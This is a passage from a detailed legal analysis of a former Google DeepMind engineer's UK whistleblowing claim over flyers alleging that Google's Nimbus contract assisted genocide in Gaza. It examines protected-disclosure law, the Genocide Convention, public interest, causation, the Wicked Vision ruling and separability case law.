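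He would then have to show that it was reasonable to tell his colleagues. The tribunal would consider how serious the wrong was, whether it was continuing, and whether he revealed anything that Google had a duty to keep confidential for someone else. If he relied on having already told Google, the tribunal would also consider how Google had responded and whether he had followed any authorised procedure. In his favour, handing a flyer to a colleague generally does an employer less harm than sending it to a newspaper, and the lines reported so far reveal no customer secrets. Google could answer that his colleagues had no power to stop the contract, and that he was trying to recruit them to a campaign.

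For the last flyers, at least, section 43G seems a more realistic fallback than section 43H. Section 43H has the advantage of requiring no earlier step, and few alleged wrongs are more serious than helping a genocide. But the wrong must itself be exceptionally serious, and his reasonable belief that it was is not enough. Relying on section 43H could therefore lead the tribunal to decide what Google actually supplied and how much it mattered, which he would prefer to avoid if he can win on reasonable belief.

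### Agreements that silence staff

Google might also argue that the flyers broke a promise in his contract, such as a duty not to disparage the company. Under section 43J, any term of an agreement between a worker and his employer is void so far as it purports to stop him making a protected disclosure. This helps him only if the flyers were protected disclosures rather than just criticism.

Google's non-disparagement clause became news in the autumn of 2026, largely because of Liguori, another engineer, who criticised Google in public although she had signed a lifetime agreement not to. She told Breese that she had always been ready to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". No report describes her as involved in the claimant's case.

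Other DeepMind researchers were challenging the clause by early November. They warned that it could stop people raising concerns about AI safety, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google also promised not to enforce the clause against former staff, but researchers still wanted it to change the older contracts. They have a reason to insist, since a company can withdraw such a promise more easily than it can restore a deleted term.

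Section 43J might not protect someone in Liguori's position. Because she spoke to journalists, she would probably have to meet the conditions of section 43G or 43H before she could say that the clause was void. She does not need to make that argument as long as Google keeps its promise.

The promise came about a year after the claimant left, so it is weak evidence of how his managers treated protest in 2025. Section 43J could matter to him more directly if he settles, because it applies to settlement agreements as well as employment contracts. Google could pay him to drop the claim and to keep the sum confidential, but it could not make him promise never to repeat a protected disclosure.

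## Is helping a genocide a legal wrong the whistleblowing law covers?

Even if a tribunal accepts that the engineer gave Google information, the law protects him only if he reasonably believed that it tended to show one of six kinds of wrong. Foxglove describes the wrong as a failure to prevent genocide. That may be the hardest version of his case to win, because the duty to prevent genocide is a promise that states made to each other. He would probably have a stronger case if he said he believed that Israel's forces were committing crimes with Google's help. Either way, he needs to show only a reasonable belief, so he could win this point without the tribunal deciding whether Israel committed genocide.

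### The six wrongs

Section 43B(1) of the Employment Rights Act 1996 lists six kinds of wrong that the whistleblowing law covers. Paragraph (a) covers information tending to show that "a criminal offence has been committed, is being committed", or probably will be. Paragraph (b) covers a person's past, present or likely breach of "any legal obligation to which he is subject". The other four are a miscarriage of justice, danger to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of the other five.

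Section 43B(2), as reproduced in the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), makes it "immaterial" whether the wrong happens "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere", and whether the relevant law is British or that "of any other country or territory". The engineer can therefore rely on events in Gaza and on American or Israeli law. It is less clear whether he can rely on a treaty. The subsection mentions only the laws of countries and territories, but he could argue that "any legal obligation" in paragraph (b) is wide enough to include an international one.

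The wrongdoer doesn't have to be the employer. Argence-Lafon's protected disclosures, for example, were about an oil company. The engineer's information could qualify if it tended to show that Israeli soldiers were committing crimes, even if Google's part in them was lawful.

### The duty to prevent genocide

The Genocide Convention of 1948 defines genocide as killing or certain other acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. In Article I, the states that joined the treaty "undertake to prevent and to punish" it.

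The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, explained the duty to prevent genocide in *Bosnia v Serbia* in 2007. It held that Serbia had not itself committed genocide at Srebrenica in 1995 but had broken the Convention by failing to prevent it. Once a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk of genocide, it must use all means reasonably available to prevent it. How much it must do depends largely on its influence over the people likely to commit the crime.

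The ICJ was deciding what one state owed another, and Google is not a party to the Convention. The court's reasoning therefore doesn't directly apply to Google, even though a large technology supplier may have some influence over an army that uses its services. English courts also don't generally enforce a treaty unless Parliament has made it part of domestic law. Parliament has made genocide a crime, but it has not given companies a general duty to prevent it.

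The engineer might point to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should avoid contributing to abuses and check for them. But these principles are not binding, and section 43B(1)(b) requires a legal obligation. Article IV of the Convention is more useful to him because it requires states to punish "private individuals" who commit genocide or are complicit in it. It supports an argument about crime, but does little to establish that a company has a duty to prevent genocide.

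### Genocide and war crimes as criminal offences

The International Criminal Court Act 2001 makes genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes offences under the law of England and Wales. Section 51 covers people who commit these crimes, and section 52 covers people who assist in them. Section 52 can apply even if the main crime took place abroad and the person who committed it has no connection with Britain.

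| Conduct | Can it be an offence under the 2001 Act? |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone commits genocide or a war crime in England or Wales | Yes |
| A UK national or resident commits one abroad | Yes |
| A soldier who is neither a UK national nor a UK resident commits one in Gaza | No |
| Someone in England intentionally helps that soldier | Yes |
| A UK national or resident intentionally helps from abroad | Yes |
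| A foreign company that is not resident in the UK helps from abroad | No |

The Act applies to a "person", which in British statutes normally includes a company. English courts, unlike the International Criminal Court, are not limited to trying individuals. A Google company could therefore commit the offence of assisting, at least in principle.

Much would depend on where people did the work. None of the reports identifies the Google company that supplies Israel under the Nimbus contract or shows whether anyone in London was involved. The engineer told Foxglove that "our work on AI was sold to facilitate genocide". If he means that Google sold Israel models that DeepMind staff developed in London, he could argue that some of the assistance took place in England. Google could reply that building a general-purpose model does not assist any particular crime.

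The mental element is a bigger obstacle. Under English law, a helper must know the essential facts and intend to assist. For genocide, the helper must also intend to help the main offender act with the intent to destroy a group. This would be very hard to prove about a company that sold cloud services to a whole government. War crimes are a more promising basis because many of them, such as deliberately attacking civilians, do not require an intent to destroy a group. The engineer's stated belief also covers war crimes, so he may well have had both in mind.

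Foreign law could fill some of the gaps in the table. Israel has had a statute against genocide since 1950, and the United States has one too. If the engineer reasonably believed that soldiers in Gaza were committing genocide, he could argue that he believed they were breaking Israeli law. Section 43B(2) treats a breach of foreign law the same as a breach of English law.

Parliament has made genocide and war crimes offences in English law, which helps the engineer's case. In *R v Jones* (2006), protesters who had tried to obstruct preparations for the Iraq war argued that they were preventing the crime of aggression. The House of Lords held that aggression was a crime in international law but not in English law, because Parliament had not made it one. A worker who complained only that a war was illegal might therefore struggle under paragraph (a).

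### Why he does not have to be right

The engineer does not have to prove that Google committed an offence, and he would almost certainly fail if he had to. The leading authority on this is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007). Babula, an American, took over a business studies class at a London college in 2004. Students told him that the previous lecturer had separated Muslims from non-Muslims, used the lessons to teach religion, and wished for a September 11-style attack in London. Babula reported this to the CIA and the FBI and told the college he had done so.

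He said he believed the lecturer had incited racial hatred, which was an offence. The employment tribunal held that the remarks could at most have incited religious hatred, which was not an offence at the time, and so his disclosure was not protected. The tribunal followed an earlier appeal ruling, *Kraus v Penna*, under which a worker had no protection if the legal obligation he had in mind did not exist. That rule might well have defeated the engineer's argument about the duty to prevent genocide.

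The Court of Appeal overturned this approach and sent the case back. According to Thompsons Solicitors' *Babula v Waltham Forest College*, the court held that the facts need not disclose an actual crime or "an identified legal obligation". Lord Justice Wall explained in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* that the worker must actually hold the belief and that it must be reasonable by an objective standard, conditions that a mistaken belief can meet.

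Babula was wrong about which kinds of hatred the criminal law covered. If the engineer thought that the duty to prevent genocide applied to companies, he made a comparable mistake about who a real obligation applies to. He can also quote an earlier EAT ruling, *Bolton School v Evans*, in which the EAT said that a worker does not lose protection merely because the employer can show, "for reasons not immediately apparent to the employee", that the duty does not apply to it. An AI engineer is unlikely to know the ICJ's case law on state responsibility.

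Google could answer that anyone who reads Article I can see that it is addressed to states. The EAT also accepted in *Bolton* that some cases may require "a relatively detailed appreciation" of the legal obligation before a belief in its breach is reasonable. The more the engineer relies on treaty law, the more he invites that response. He avoids it by saying he thought it was a crime to help an army that was committing war crimes. That belief is broadly correct, as long as the help is intentional.

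The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT) applied the same approach in *Bibescu* in February 2026. Bibescu, an accountant, told her employer that a contractor who checked her work was disqualified from being a company director and did not belong to a professional body. The employment tribunal rejected her disclosures because she had produced no evidence of the relevant law and had not shown that anyone had broken it. The EAT held that the tribunal should instead have decided what she believed at the time, and then whether that belief was reasonable for someone in her position. A tribunal that rejected the engineer's disclosures only because the Genocide Convention does not bind companies would probably make the same error.

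### More than a moral objection

The engineer has to show that he had some legal wrong in mind. Korshunova, a sales executive at a brokerage, found that her managing director had been using her screen to message traders without saying who he was. She told him that this was wrong and that her clients disliked it. The employment tribunal accepted that she thought there must be a legal obligation to be open with clients, and that she reasonably thought her colleagues were breaking industry guidance or rules.

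The Employment Appeal Tribunal decided that this was not enough in *Eiger Securities LLP v Korshunova* (2016). Mrs Justice Slade held that people may think an action wrong because it is "immoral, undesirable or in breach of guidance" even if it is lawful. The original tribunal should have identified the legal obligation that Korshunova believed the firm had broken, though not in detail. In an obvious case, it would not have needed to identify the obligation's source. Slade's example of an obvious case was *Bolton*, where a teacher broke into a school's computer system to show that pupils' private information was not secure, and everyone could see the potential legal problem.

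*Eiger* and *Babula* are easy to reconcile. A worker can be wrong about the law, but he must have believed that someone was breaking it.

The engineer starts in a better position than Korshunova because genocide is the name of a crime, and few people would read "forces committing genocide" as a complaint about manners or industry guidance. But the accusation against Google is that it supplies such forces, and it is less obvious that a company breaks the law by doing so. The flyer's question about pay and his emails about the AI principles look more like moral appeals.

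The tribunal will give more weight to what he wrote at the time than to how his lawyers now describe it. A message telling human resources that the contract might make Google complicit in war crimes would be strong evidence that he had the criminal law in mind. If he wrote only that the contract was shameful, Google could say that he thought of the legal argument only after he lost his job. He might deny this in evidence, but would have little to support him.

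His lawyers also need to be specific. In *Babula*, the college asked ten questions about the alleged wrongs, including which offence the claimant had in mind, what its components were and how the facts met them. Google could ask similar questions. If the engineer can truthfully say he thought a crime was involved, his lawyers could plead the crime of assisting genocide as well as the duty to prevent it, and name the sections of the 2001 Act. He wouldn't have to say he knew the section numbers.

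### Danger to life as an alternative

He may not need to show that he believed anyone was breaking the law. Paragraph (d) covers information that "the health or safety of any individual" is at risk, and section 43B(2) extends this to people abroad. If he reasonably believed his information tended to show that Google's technology was helping an army endanger civilians in Gaza, he could rely on paragraph (d) even if every strike was lawful. Babula also relied on danger to safety, along with the alleged crime, alleged breach of duty and concealment.

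Google could object that, on this reading, any employee of an arms manufacturer would make a qualifying disclosure by saying that the company's weapons are dangerous. The wording does seem wide enough for that, though a tribunal might doubt whether the remark discloses any information or serves the public interest. The engineer would also have to connect Google's services to the danger, and the reported lines from the flyers do not do so.

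No report mentions paragraph (d). If it is missing from his claim form, he may need the tribunal's permission to add it, and it would be better to ask early.

### What he could have known about Google's role

By autumn 2025 the engineer could find much published support for believing that Israel's forces were committing serious crimes, but there was less evidence that Google was helping to commit them.

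The terms of the Nimbus contract help his case. According to Breese, they prevented Google and Amazon from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. If so, Google could not easily have cut off the Ministry of Defence, whatever it learned about the war. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) describes the contract as supplying AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons makers. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported, based on internal documents, that in the weeks after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 Google staff had worked to give Israel's military more access to AI tools.

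None of this shows that soldiers used Google's tools to commit a crime. Breese writes that the ministry has used them to identify and surveil Palestinians, citing the New York Times and the Center for Constitutional Rights, a campaign group. The March 2024 New York Times story was about soldiers using Google Photos, a consumer service, with another company's facial recognition software. It supports a belief that Israel's forces used a Google product in Gaza, but is weaker evidence about Nimbus.

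Google denied that its work with Israel was directed at sensitive military workloads "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". This wording leaves some room for other military work, such as logistics or administration. It also describes the purpose of the contract, so it does not rule out a customer having used the services in another way. Still, the engineer had presumably seen statements like this, and Google will ask why he didn't believe them.

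According to Breese, documents that journalists obtained in late October 2025 showed that Google and Amazon had agreed to use a secret code to warn Israel if a foreign authority ordered them to hand over Israeli data. The documents probably came too late to help the engineer directly, because he could not have relied on them when he wrote his flyers. They might help him indirectly, since tribunals may treat the truth of an allegation as evidence that the worker's belief was reasonable, but the code was about access to data and had little to do with attacks on civilians.

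### What he could have known about the war

Four international bodies had taken steps that he could point to by the time he left, or shortly before.

| Body and date | What it did | What it did not decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICJ, January 2024 | In a case brought by South Africa, it ordered Israel to take all measures in its power to prevent acts of genocide in Gaza | Whether Israel was committing genocide |
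| International Criminal Court, November 2024 | It issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister, for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity | Whether they were guilty; the warrants did not allege genocide |
| UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, July 2025 | She accused companies of sustaining Israel's "crimes of apartheid and genocide" and named Google's parent, Alphabet | Legal liability; a rapporteur is an independent expert, not a judge |
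| UN commission of inquiry, 16 September 2025 | It concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza | Whether any company was liable; its findings do not bind a court |

Israel denies committing genocide and rejected the commission's report as false. It says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence and within international law. The British government said in September 2025 that it had not concluded that Israel was acting with genocidal intent. Google could cite this to show that informed people disagreed, but the government's position would not by itself make the engineer's belief unreasonable.

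The special rapporteur's report is the most useful to him because it connects the alleged crimes to Google's parent company. According to Computer Weekly, it described an increasing supply of cloud infrastructure, data analysis and AI targeting systems to Israel, and argued that companies doing proper human rights checks would have withdrawn "long ago". That passage is about the industry as a whole, so it does not establish what Google supplied, and failing to carry out voluntary checks is not a crime. But an engineer who read it could reasonably have thought that his employer had a legal problem.

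His colleagues seem to have known about such accusations. Sofia Liguori's letter to her team described Google as "officially recognized and listed" as complicit in genocide. That overstates the authority of any UN expert, but it suggests how DeepMind staff might have understood the accusation that summer.

The commission's finding is stronger on genocide but may have come too late. Most of the engineer's messages probably predate it if he lost his job in September, though the last flyers may have come after it if he left in late October. He would need dates to match each disclosure to what he knew that day.

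An authoritative outside opinion can make a belief reasonable. In a case that reached the Employment Appeal Tribunal (2024), an employment tribunal thought a worker was likely to show that he had reasonably believed there was a breach of a legal obligation, given a regulator's advice to him. The engineer had no such advice. He was relying on public reports, and none of the four bodies regulates Google. Even so, a tribunal would find it hard to call his belief about Israel's forces unreasonable when a UN court had thought the risk serious enough to order protective measures.

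Google has a better chance of challenging the engineer's belief about its own role, especially if someone answered his concerns. In *Argence-Lafon v Ark Syndicate Management Ltd* (2025), the underwriter's early belief that an insurance claim was fraudulent was reasonable. His managers arranged two long meetings with the loss adjusters, obtained written answers to his questions and paid for a second opinion. The employment tribunal held that he could no longer reasonably believe the claim was fraudulent after the experts agreed it was probably genuine, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal found no error in this.

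If human resources gave the engineer a detailed explanation of what Google supplied and how it prevented misuse, his last flyers could be harder to defend than his first. There are no reports that it did. Telling him to stop raising the subject would not count as an answer, and neither would a general press statement. The underwriter's critics had examined the same oil well he was worried about, whereas no independent body has published a comparable examination of how Israel's forces used Nimbus.

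The engineer is in some respects a better judge of this than a member of the public, and the tribunal must take his position into account under *Bibescu*. A research engineer would understand how an army might use object tracking, and might know which models Google sold through its cloud business. But his expertise could count against him if he had access to information that contradicted the flyers and never checked it.

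### Public interest

The engineer must also have reasonably believed that he made each disclosure in the public interest. Parliament added this condition in 2013 because workers had been using whistleblowing law in disputes about their own contracts.

The main case is the Court of Appeal's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017). Nurmohamed ran an estate agency's Mayfair office and believed the company was manipulating its accounts to reduce commission. He had an obvious personal interest, but he also told a director that the company was misstating £2 million to £3 million of costs and liabilities, and that this affected the pay of more than 100 senior managers. The court upheld the tribunal's decision that he reasonably believed his disclosures were in the public interest.

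Duggan, in *Whistleblowing self interest and public interest*, quotes Lord Justice Underhill's view that the answer depends on "the character of the interest served" and not simply on how many people share it. The Court of Appeal listed four relevant factors, and the engineer does well on nearly all of them:

- **How many people the disclosure served.** He can point to the whole population of Gaza. According to Breese, Israeli military officials have put the number killed there at 70,000.
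- **What interests were at stake.** They include people's lives, which matter far more than the commission in Nurmohamed's case.
- **What kind of wrong it was.** The law firm Kingsley Napley (2017) explains that deliberate wrongdoing is more likely to engage the public interest. Google signed the contract deliberately, but it denies that the work was for weapons or intelligence services, so this factor is more open to argument.
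- **Who the alleged wrongdoer was.** A large or prominent wrongdoer makes a public interest more likely. Google and the armed forces of a state are both.

These factors matter most when a worker also has something to gain, and nothing reported so far suggests that the engineer did. Argence-Lafon, by contrast, dropped his allegations for seven months and revived them after his manager said he faced a formal performance review. The tribunal concluded that he was trying to derail the review. Google would need evidence of something similar, such as a poor appraisal shortly before the first flyers.

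Google may argue that the engineer's real aim was to build support for a union. That would not settle whether he believed his disclosures were in the public interest, because he could have wanted a union and also wanted the public to benefit from what he told people. In *Bibescu*, the EAT said that even a worker whose sole aim was to discredit a colleague might genuinely believe that her disclosure was in the public interest, and that the tribunal had to decide whether she did.

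Google would do better to ask how telling other engineers would benefit the public. He could reasonably answer that staff protests preceded Google's original AI principles in 2018, so he could have thought that informed colleagues would press the company again. That explains why he addressed the flyers to them, though it also fits Google's argument that he was running a campaign.

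## Was whistleblowing the reason he lost his job?

Even if the engineer made a protected disclosure, his dismissal was automatically unfair only if the disclosure was the main reason for it. Until December 2026 he might have avoided that test by claiming that the dismissal was also a detriment, which is easier to link to whistleblowing. The Supreme Court ended that option on 2 December in its *Wicked Vision* ruling.

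The order of events also makes his claim harder to prove. His job ended after he handed out more flyers, so if Google did dismiss him, the flyers are the most obvious reason. But he gave them to colleagues, so of all his communications they are the least likely to count as disclosures to his employer. If he made a stronger disclosure earlier, on a forum or to human resources, Google can point out that he kept his job afterwards.

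### Main reason or material influence

Section 103A of the Employment Rights Act 1996 sets out the main-reason test for dismissal. The courts take "reason" to mean the facts the employer knew, or the beliefs it held, that led it to dismiss.

Section 47B protects workers from any detriment "on the ground that" they made a protected disclosure. In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), the Court of Appeal held that the disclosure need only have had a material (more than trivial) influence on the employer. Irwin Mitchell's *Can an employee allege their dismissal is a detriment for whistleblowing?* (2025) describes detriment claims as "much easier" to establish for this reason.

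Suppose Google's managers were mainly annoyed that the engineer was encouraging colleagues to unionise, but also disliked his accusation about Israel. If they gave him a warning, the accusation could have influenced them enough for him to win a detriment claim. If they dismissed him, the accusation would not have been their main reason, and his claim under section 103A would fail.

A claimant can still fail under the lower test, as happened in *Fecitt*. Three nurses at a walk-in centre reported that a colleague had exaggerated his qualifications. Staff fell out over the report, and some became hostile to the nurses. Managers moved two of the nurses and stopped giving shifts to the third. The Court of Appeal upheld the finding that the managers had acted to get the workplace functioning again, not because of the disclosures. It added that tribunals should be sceptical of such explanations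 when the whistleblower has done nothing wrong.

The engineer does not have to identify a single message as the reason he lost his job. In *El-Megrisi v Azad University* (2009), the EAT held that a tribunal should consider several protected disclosures together when it decides whether they were the main reason for a dismissal. Messages about unionising or the AI principles would count only if they were also protected disclosures.

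### Who has to prove the reason

The burden of proving why he was dismissed depends on how long he had worked for Google. If he had at least two years' service, Google must show its reason for dismissing him. Under *Kuzel v Roche Products* (2008), he would need some evidence that the real reason was whistleblowing, but would not have to prove it.

If Google failed to prove its reason for the dismissal, the tribunal could accept the engineer's, but would not have to. In *Kuzel*, the tribunal rejected both sides' explanations and found that the employee was dismissed because a manager lost his temper.

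With less than two years' service, he cannot claim ordinary unfair dismissal and must himself prove that a protected disclosure was the main reason for his dismissal, so he loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If managers kept no record of why they acted, that would therefore weaken his case, whereas with two years' service it would weaken Google's.

His length of service makes no difference to the detriment claim. He has to prove that he made a protected disclosure and that Google then put him at a disadvantage. Under section 48(2), Google must show why it acted. A poor explanation would allow the tribunal to infer that the disclosure influenced Google, but would not guarantee that he wins.

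### Why he can no longer claim the dismissal as a detriment

The dispute in *Wicked Vision* arose from a gap in the law that *Fecitt* exposed. Colleagues had mistreated the nurses in *Fecitt*, but whistleblowing law then covered only the employer's own conduct, as the law firm Edwin Coe explains. In 2013 Parliament made co-workers personally liable for detriments and made employers liable for what their staff did. But it kept section 47B(2), which stops an employee from bringing a detriment claim if "the detriment in question amounts to dismissal".

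Section 47B(2) seems clear enough, but the Court of Appeal read it narrowly in *Timis v Osipov* (2018). Osipov had been chief executive of an oil company and won a claim that it had dismissed him for whistleblowing. Kingsley Napley's *Employment Tribunal Whistleblowing Claims* (2026) recounts that the company was insolvent, so he needed to recover his losses from two directors personally. The court allowed this. According to Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, it held that section 47B(2) ruled out only a claim against the employer for its own act of dismissal.

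Employees then relied on *Osipov* in claims against their employers. They argued that the manager who dismissed them had subjected them to a detriment, for which the employer was liable. If this argument succeeded, an employee could challenge a dismissal by showing only that whistleblowing had materially influenced it.

The UK Supreme Court considered two such cases, and the facts here come from its *Agreed Statement of Facts and Issues*. Ian Rice, head of UK sales at Wicked Vision, said he had reported that the company was making staff work while they were on furlough, the pandemic scheme that paid people to stay at home. The company's owner, David Strang, dismissed him in February 2021 and called it redundancy. Gail Treadwell managed weddings and events for Barton Turns, which dismissed her in June 2022 after five months and said the reason was poor performance. Both employees asked to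 add the dismissal to their claims as a detriment, but neither tried to sue the manager involved.

One employment tribunal allowed Rice's request and another refused Treadwell's, but the EAT reversed both decisions. In November 2025 the Court of Appeal reluctantly ruled for both employees. Ion (2025) reports in *Whistleblowing dismissal as a detriment* that Lady Justice Laing thought section 47B(2) barred their claims, but her court had to follow *Osipov*. The court called the conflicting decisions "plainly unsatisfactory".

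The Supreme Court overruled *Osipov*. Lord Stephens and Lady Rose held that section 47B(2) excludes a claim if the detriment "amounts in substance to dismissal", according to Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court rules employees cannot bring whistleblowing detriment claims based on dismissal*.

According to Crane (2026), in *Richard Leiper KC acts for successful appellant in Wicked Vision v Rice*, the court accepted that a dismissal is always, in law, the act of the employer, so an employee cannot sue a co-worker over it and has to bring an unfair dismissal claim against the employer. Crane works for the chambers of Barton Turns' lead barrister, but this account of the result matches the one in Scottish Legal News.

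The ruling leaves whistleblowers better protected from a warning than from dismissal. An employee given a written warning because of a disclosure can sue the manager personally and needs to show only that the disclosure materially influenced the decision. If the manager dismisses the employee instead, the employee can sue only the employer and must meet the harder test. Crane writes that the Supreme Court recognised the difference between the tests but attributed it to the separate regimes Parliament had enacted.

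The ruling applies to the engineer even though his job ended more than a year earlier, because when a court overrules a precedent, tribunals must normally follow the new ruling in pending cases too. It also shows how long an argument over the wording of a claim can take. By April 2026, more than five years after Rice lost his job, no tribunal had heard the evidence in his case or Treadwell's. By then, Strang had died and Wicked Vision was closing down.

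### What remains of his detriment claim

The engineer can still complain about what Google did to him before his job ended. Press reports say he is claiming detriment but do not list the acts he relies on. The table shows some possible acts, including two that nobody has reported.

| What Google did | Type of claim | Link to the disclosure | Who can be liable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ended his job | Automatically unfair dismissal | Only or main reason | Google |
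| Discouraged or warned him in meetings with human resources | Detriment | More than a trivial influence | Google and the individuals involved |
| Removed his posts or restricted his access while he worked there (not reported) | Detriment | More than a trivial influence | Google and the individuals involved |
| Refused to let him withdraw a valid resignation (not reported) | Possibly detriment | More than a trivial influence | Google and the individuals involved |

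The last row could matter if the tribunal finds that he resigned. If a protected disclosure was the reason Google refused to let him withdraw his resignation, he could argue that the refusal was a detriment. *Wicked Vision* would not bar that claim, because there would be no dismissal.

His lawyers could not avoid the ruling just by calling the dismissal a detriment. According to the barrister Hobbs's summary, the Court of Appeal thought an employee should not be able to claim detriment if his complaint is in substance about dismissal and his losses result from it. That would probably rule out a complaint about the meeting in which Google told him he was leaving, but not one about a threat made weeks earlier.

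One weakness of a claim about the human resources meetings is that an impression that Google disliked his messages may not count as a detriment. Treatment is a detriment if a reasonable worker could think it had put him at a disadvantage, and an unjustified sense of grievance is not enough. A threat to his job would clearly meet that test, but a manager telling him that some colleagues found the flyers upsetting might not.

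He also must have made the disclosure before the meetings he says it caused. If he first told management about his concerns when human resources called him in, Google could not have called him in because of what he said there. He would then need to show that an earlier post, email or flyer was a protected disclosure and influenced the decision to speak to him. If there was more than one meeting, what he said at one could explain how Google treated him at the next.

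If he filed his claim before December 2026, as the May reports suggest, his lawyers drafted it while *Osipov* was still the law. They may well have claimed the dismissal both as unfair dismissal and as a detriment. If so, he loses the detriment claim over the dismissal but keeps any complaint about earlier acts. Treadwell similarly alleged two other detriments besides her dismissal. If his claim form names the dismissal as the only detriment, he would need permission to add the meetings, which are now more than a year old.

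He has a financial reason to keep pursuing the detriment claim, because it allows an award for injury to feelings. Taylor Wessing notes that this award is not available for unfair dismissal.

### If Google honestly thought he had resigned

Even if the tribunal finds that he did not resign, Google could still benefit from having honestly believed that he did, because that mistake could be its reason for ending his employment.

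In *Ely v YKK Fasteners*, a Court of Appeal case from the 1990s, an employee said he was leaving to move to Australia and then changed his mind. Because he had never given notice, the employer's insistence that he leave counted as a dismissal. The court accepted that the employer's mistaken belief that he had resigned could be its reason for dismissing him.

If the tribunal took the same view of Google, the engineer's claim under section 103A would probably fail. He could argue that Google was quick to treat an ambiguous message as a resignation only because it wanted to get rid of a whistleblower. Before *Wicked Vision*, that might have been enough to show that his disclosures had materially influenced the decision. Now he has to persuade the tribunal that the disclosures were the main reason and that the supposed resignation was an excuse.

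The less his message looked like a resignation, the harder it would be for Google to show that it honestly read it as one.

### Can Google separate the leafleting from the disclosure?

Google might accept that the flyers led to his dismissal but say it objected to how he behaved, not to what he disclosed. Lawyers call this distinction separability. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that the school had disciplined a teacher for breaking into its computer system, not for telling it about the security flaw.

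The reason for a dismissal is harder to identify when the employer objects to the disclosure's tone or manner. In *Martin v Devonshires Solicitors* (2010), an employee with a mental illness made false allegations against partners at a law firm. The firm dismissed her because she could not accept that the allegations were false and was likely to make more. The Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that these reasons were separate from the allegations, which discrimination law protected.

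But it warned employers against abusing the distinction. People who complain often use intemperate language or get details wrong, and an employer that objects to ordinary behaviour of this kind should be treated as objecting to the complaint.

*Panayiotou v Chief Constable of Hampshire* (2014) applied the same reasoning to whistleblowing. Panayiotou, a police officer, had raised concerns about how colleagues treated victims of rape and domestic violence, and an investigation largely supported him. He kept campaigning and would not accept any outcome but the one he wanted. The employment tribunal found that the force had dismissed him because of this behaviour, which took up a great deal of managers' time, together with his long absence from work. The EAT held that the tribunal was entitled to treat the campaign as separate from the disclosures.

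The Court of Appeal went further in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022). Kong, a bank's head of financial audit, told its head of legal that a template agreement did not protect the bank properly. She also questioned the head of legal's legal awareness. The head of legal was upset and said she could not work with Kong, and the bank dismissed Kong.

The employment tribunal found that the managers dismissed Kong because of the personal criticism, not because of what she had said about the agreement. The Court of Appeal upheld this finding, although the criticism and the disclosure came up in the same conversation. It held that conduct does not have to reach any particular level of seriousness to be separable from a disclosure. The outcome depends on the decision-makers' actual reasons, and tribunals should look closely at an employer's claim that it objected only to how a disclosure was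 made.

*Kong* helps Google because Google could win on this point without showing that the engineer did anything very bad. But it would have to prove, or at least explain, what it objected to. His belief claim involves a similar distinction but a different test.

Google's argument about leafleting would be strongest if it had a rule against handing out flyers in the office and applied it to everyone. If staff had advertised charity events or other political causes without trouble, the tribunal would probably conclude that Google objected to the flyers' subject. Even a consistent rule might not be enough, because if a flyer was itself a protected disclosure, handing it out was the act of disclosing. Panayiotou's years of campaigning, by contrast, went well beyond his original reports. Google could still reply that the engineer was free to give managers the same information in another form.

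The relevant details of the emails would include how many people he wrote to, how often, and whether he used mailing lists that Google reserved for work. Google would find it hard to present a single message to his team as misuse of its systems, but much easier if he had kept emailing thousands of people after complaints.

If Google really objected to his emails about the AI principles or unionising, it may not need to distinguish its reason from any whistleblowing, because those emails probably were not protected disclosures. But if it said it dismissed him for promoting a union, that reason would fall under the separate legal protection for union activities.

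Google's best argument may be that he lost his job for defying an instruction, but that depends on what human resources told him. If he was told to stop leaving flyers on desks and take his concerns to a named manager, the instruction restricted only how he raised them. But if he was told to stop linking Google to the war, the disclosure itself was forbidden, and Google would struggle to argue that losing his job for ignoring that instruction had nothing to do with whistleblowing.

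The "strong impression" Foxglove reports is closer to a ban on the subject. But if human resources never gave him a clear instruction, Google can hardly argue that he defied one.

Google might also argue that the word "genocide" broke the rule against "aggressive language" that Sofia Liguori described. After *Martin*, a tribunal would have reason to be wary of this argument, because the engineer used the word to say what he thought was wrong. The argument would be stronger if he had insulted individual colleagues, but none of the reports suggests that he did.

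### What the people who dismissed him knew

A manager cannot dismiss someone because of a disclosure he has never heard of. In *Nicol v World Travel and Tourism Council* (2024), the EAT held that the decision-maker must know at least part of the disclosure's substance, so that he knows what the employee was concerned about. Knowing only that the employee has made some kind of disclosure is not enough.

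It should be easy to show that the decision-maker knew what the flyers alleged, because anyone who read the line about "forces committing genocide" knew the gist of the accusation. This is harder to show for the forum posts. If human resources heard only that an engineer had been "posting about Gaza", it might not have known that he was alleging a legal wrong. The same problem arises if he explained his concerns carefully to one manager but another, who had seen only the flyers, decided that he should go.

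An exception applies when a manager hides the real reason. In *Royal Mail v Jhuti* (2019), a new employee told her line manager that a colleague was breaking the rules on customer discounts. He pressed her to withdraw the allegation, then built a false case that she was bad at her job. Another manager believed him and dismissed her in good faith. The Supreme Court held that the disclosure was still the reason for her dismissal. If someone senior to an employee decides to get rid of her for whistleblowing and invents another reason, the tribunal should disregard the invented reason and identify the real one.

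The law firm Clarkslegal says the case makes it harder for employers to rely on a decision-maker's ignorance if "another employee has manipulated them". That is slightly too broad, because the ruling concerned a manager above the whistleblower. It would not normally apply if a colleague had exaggerated a complaint about the engineer's flyers.

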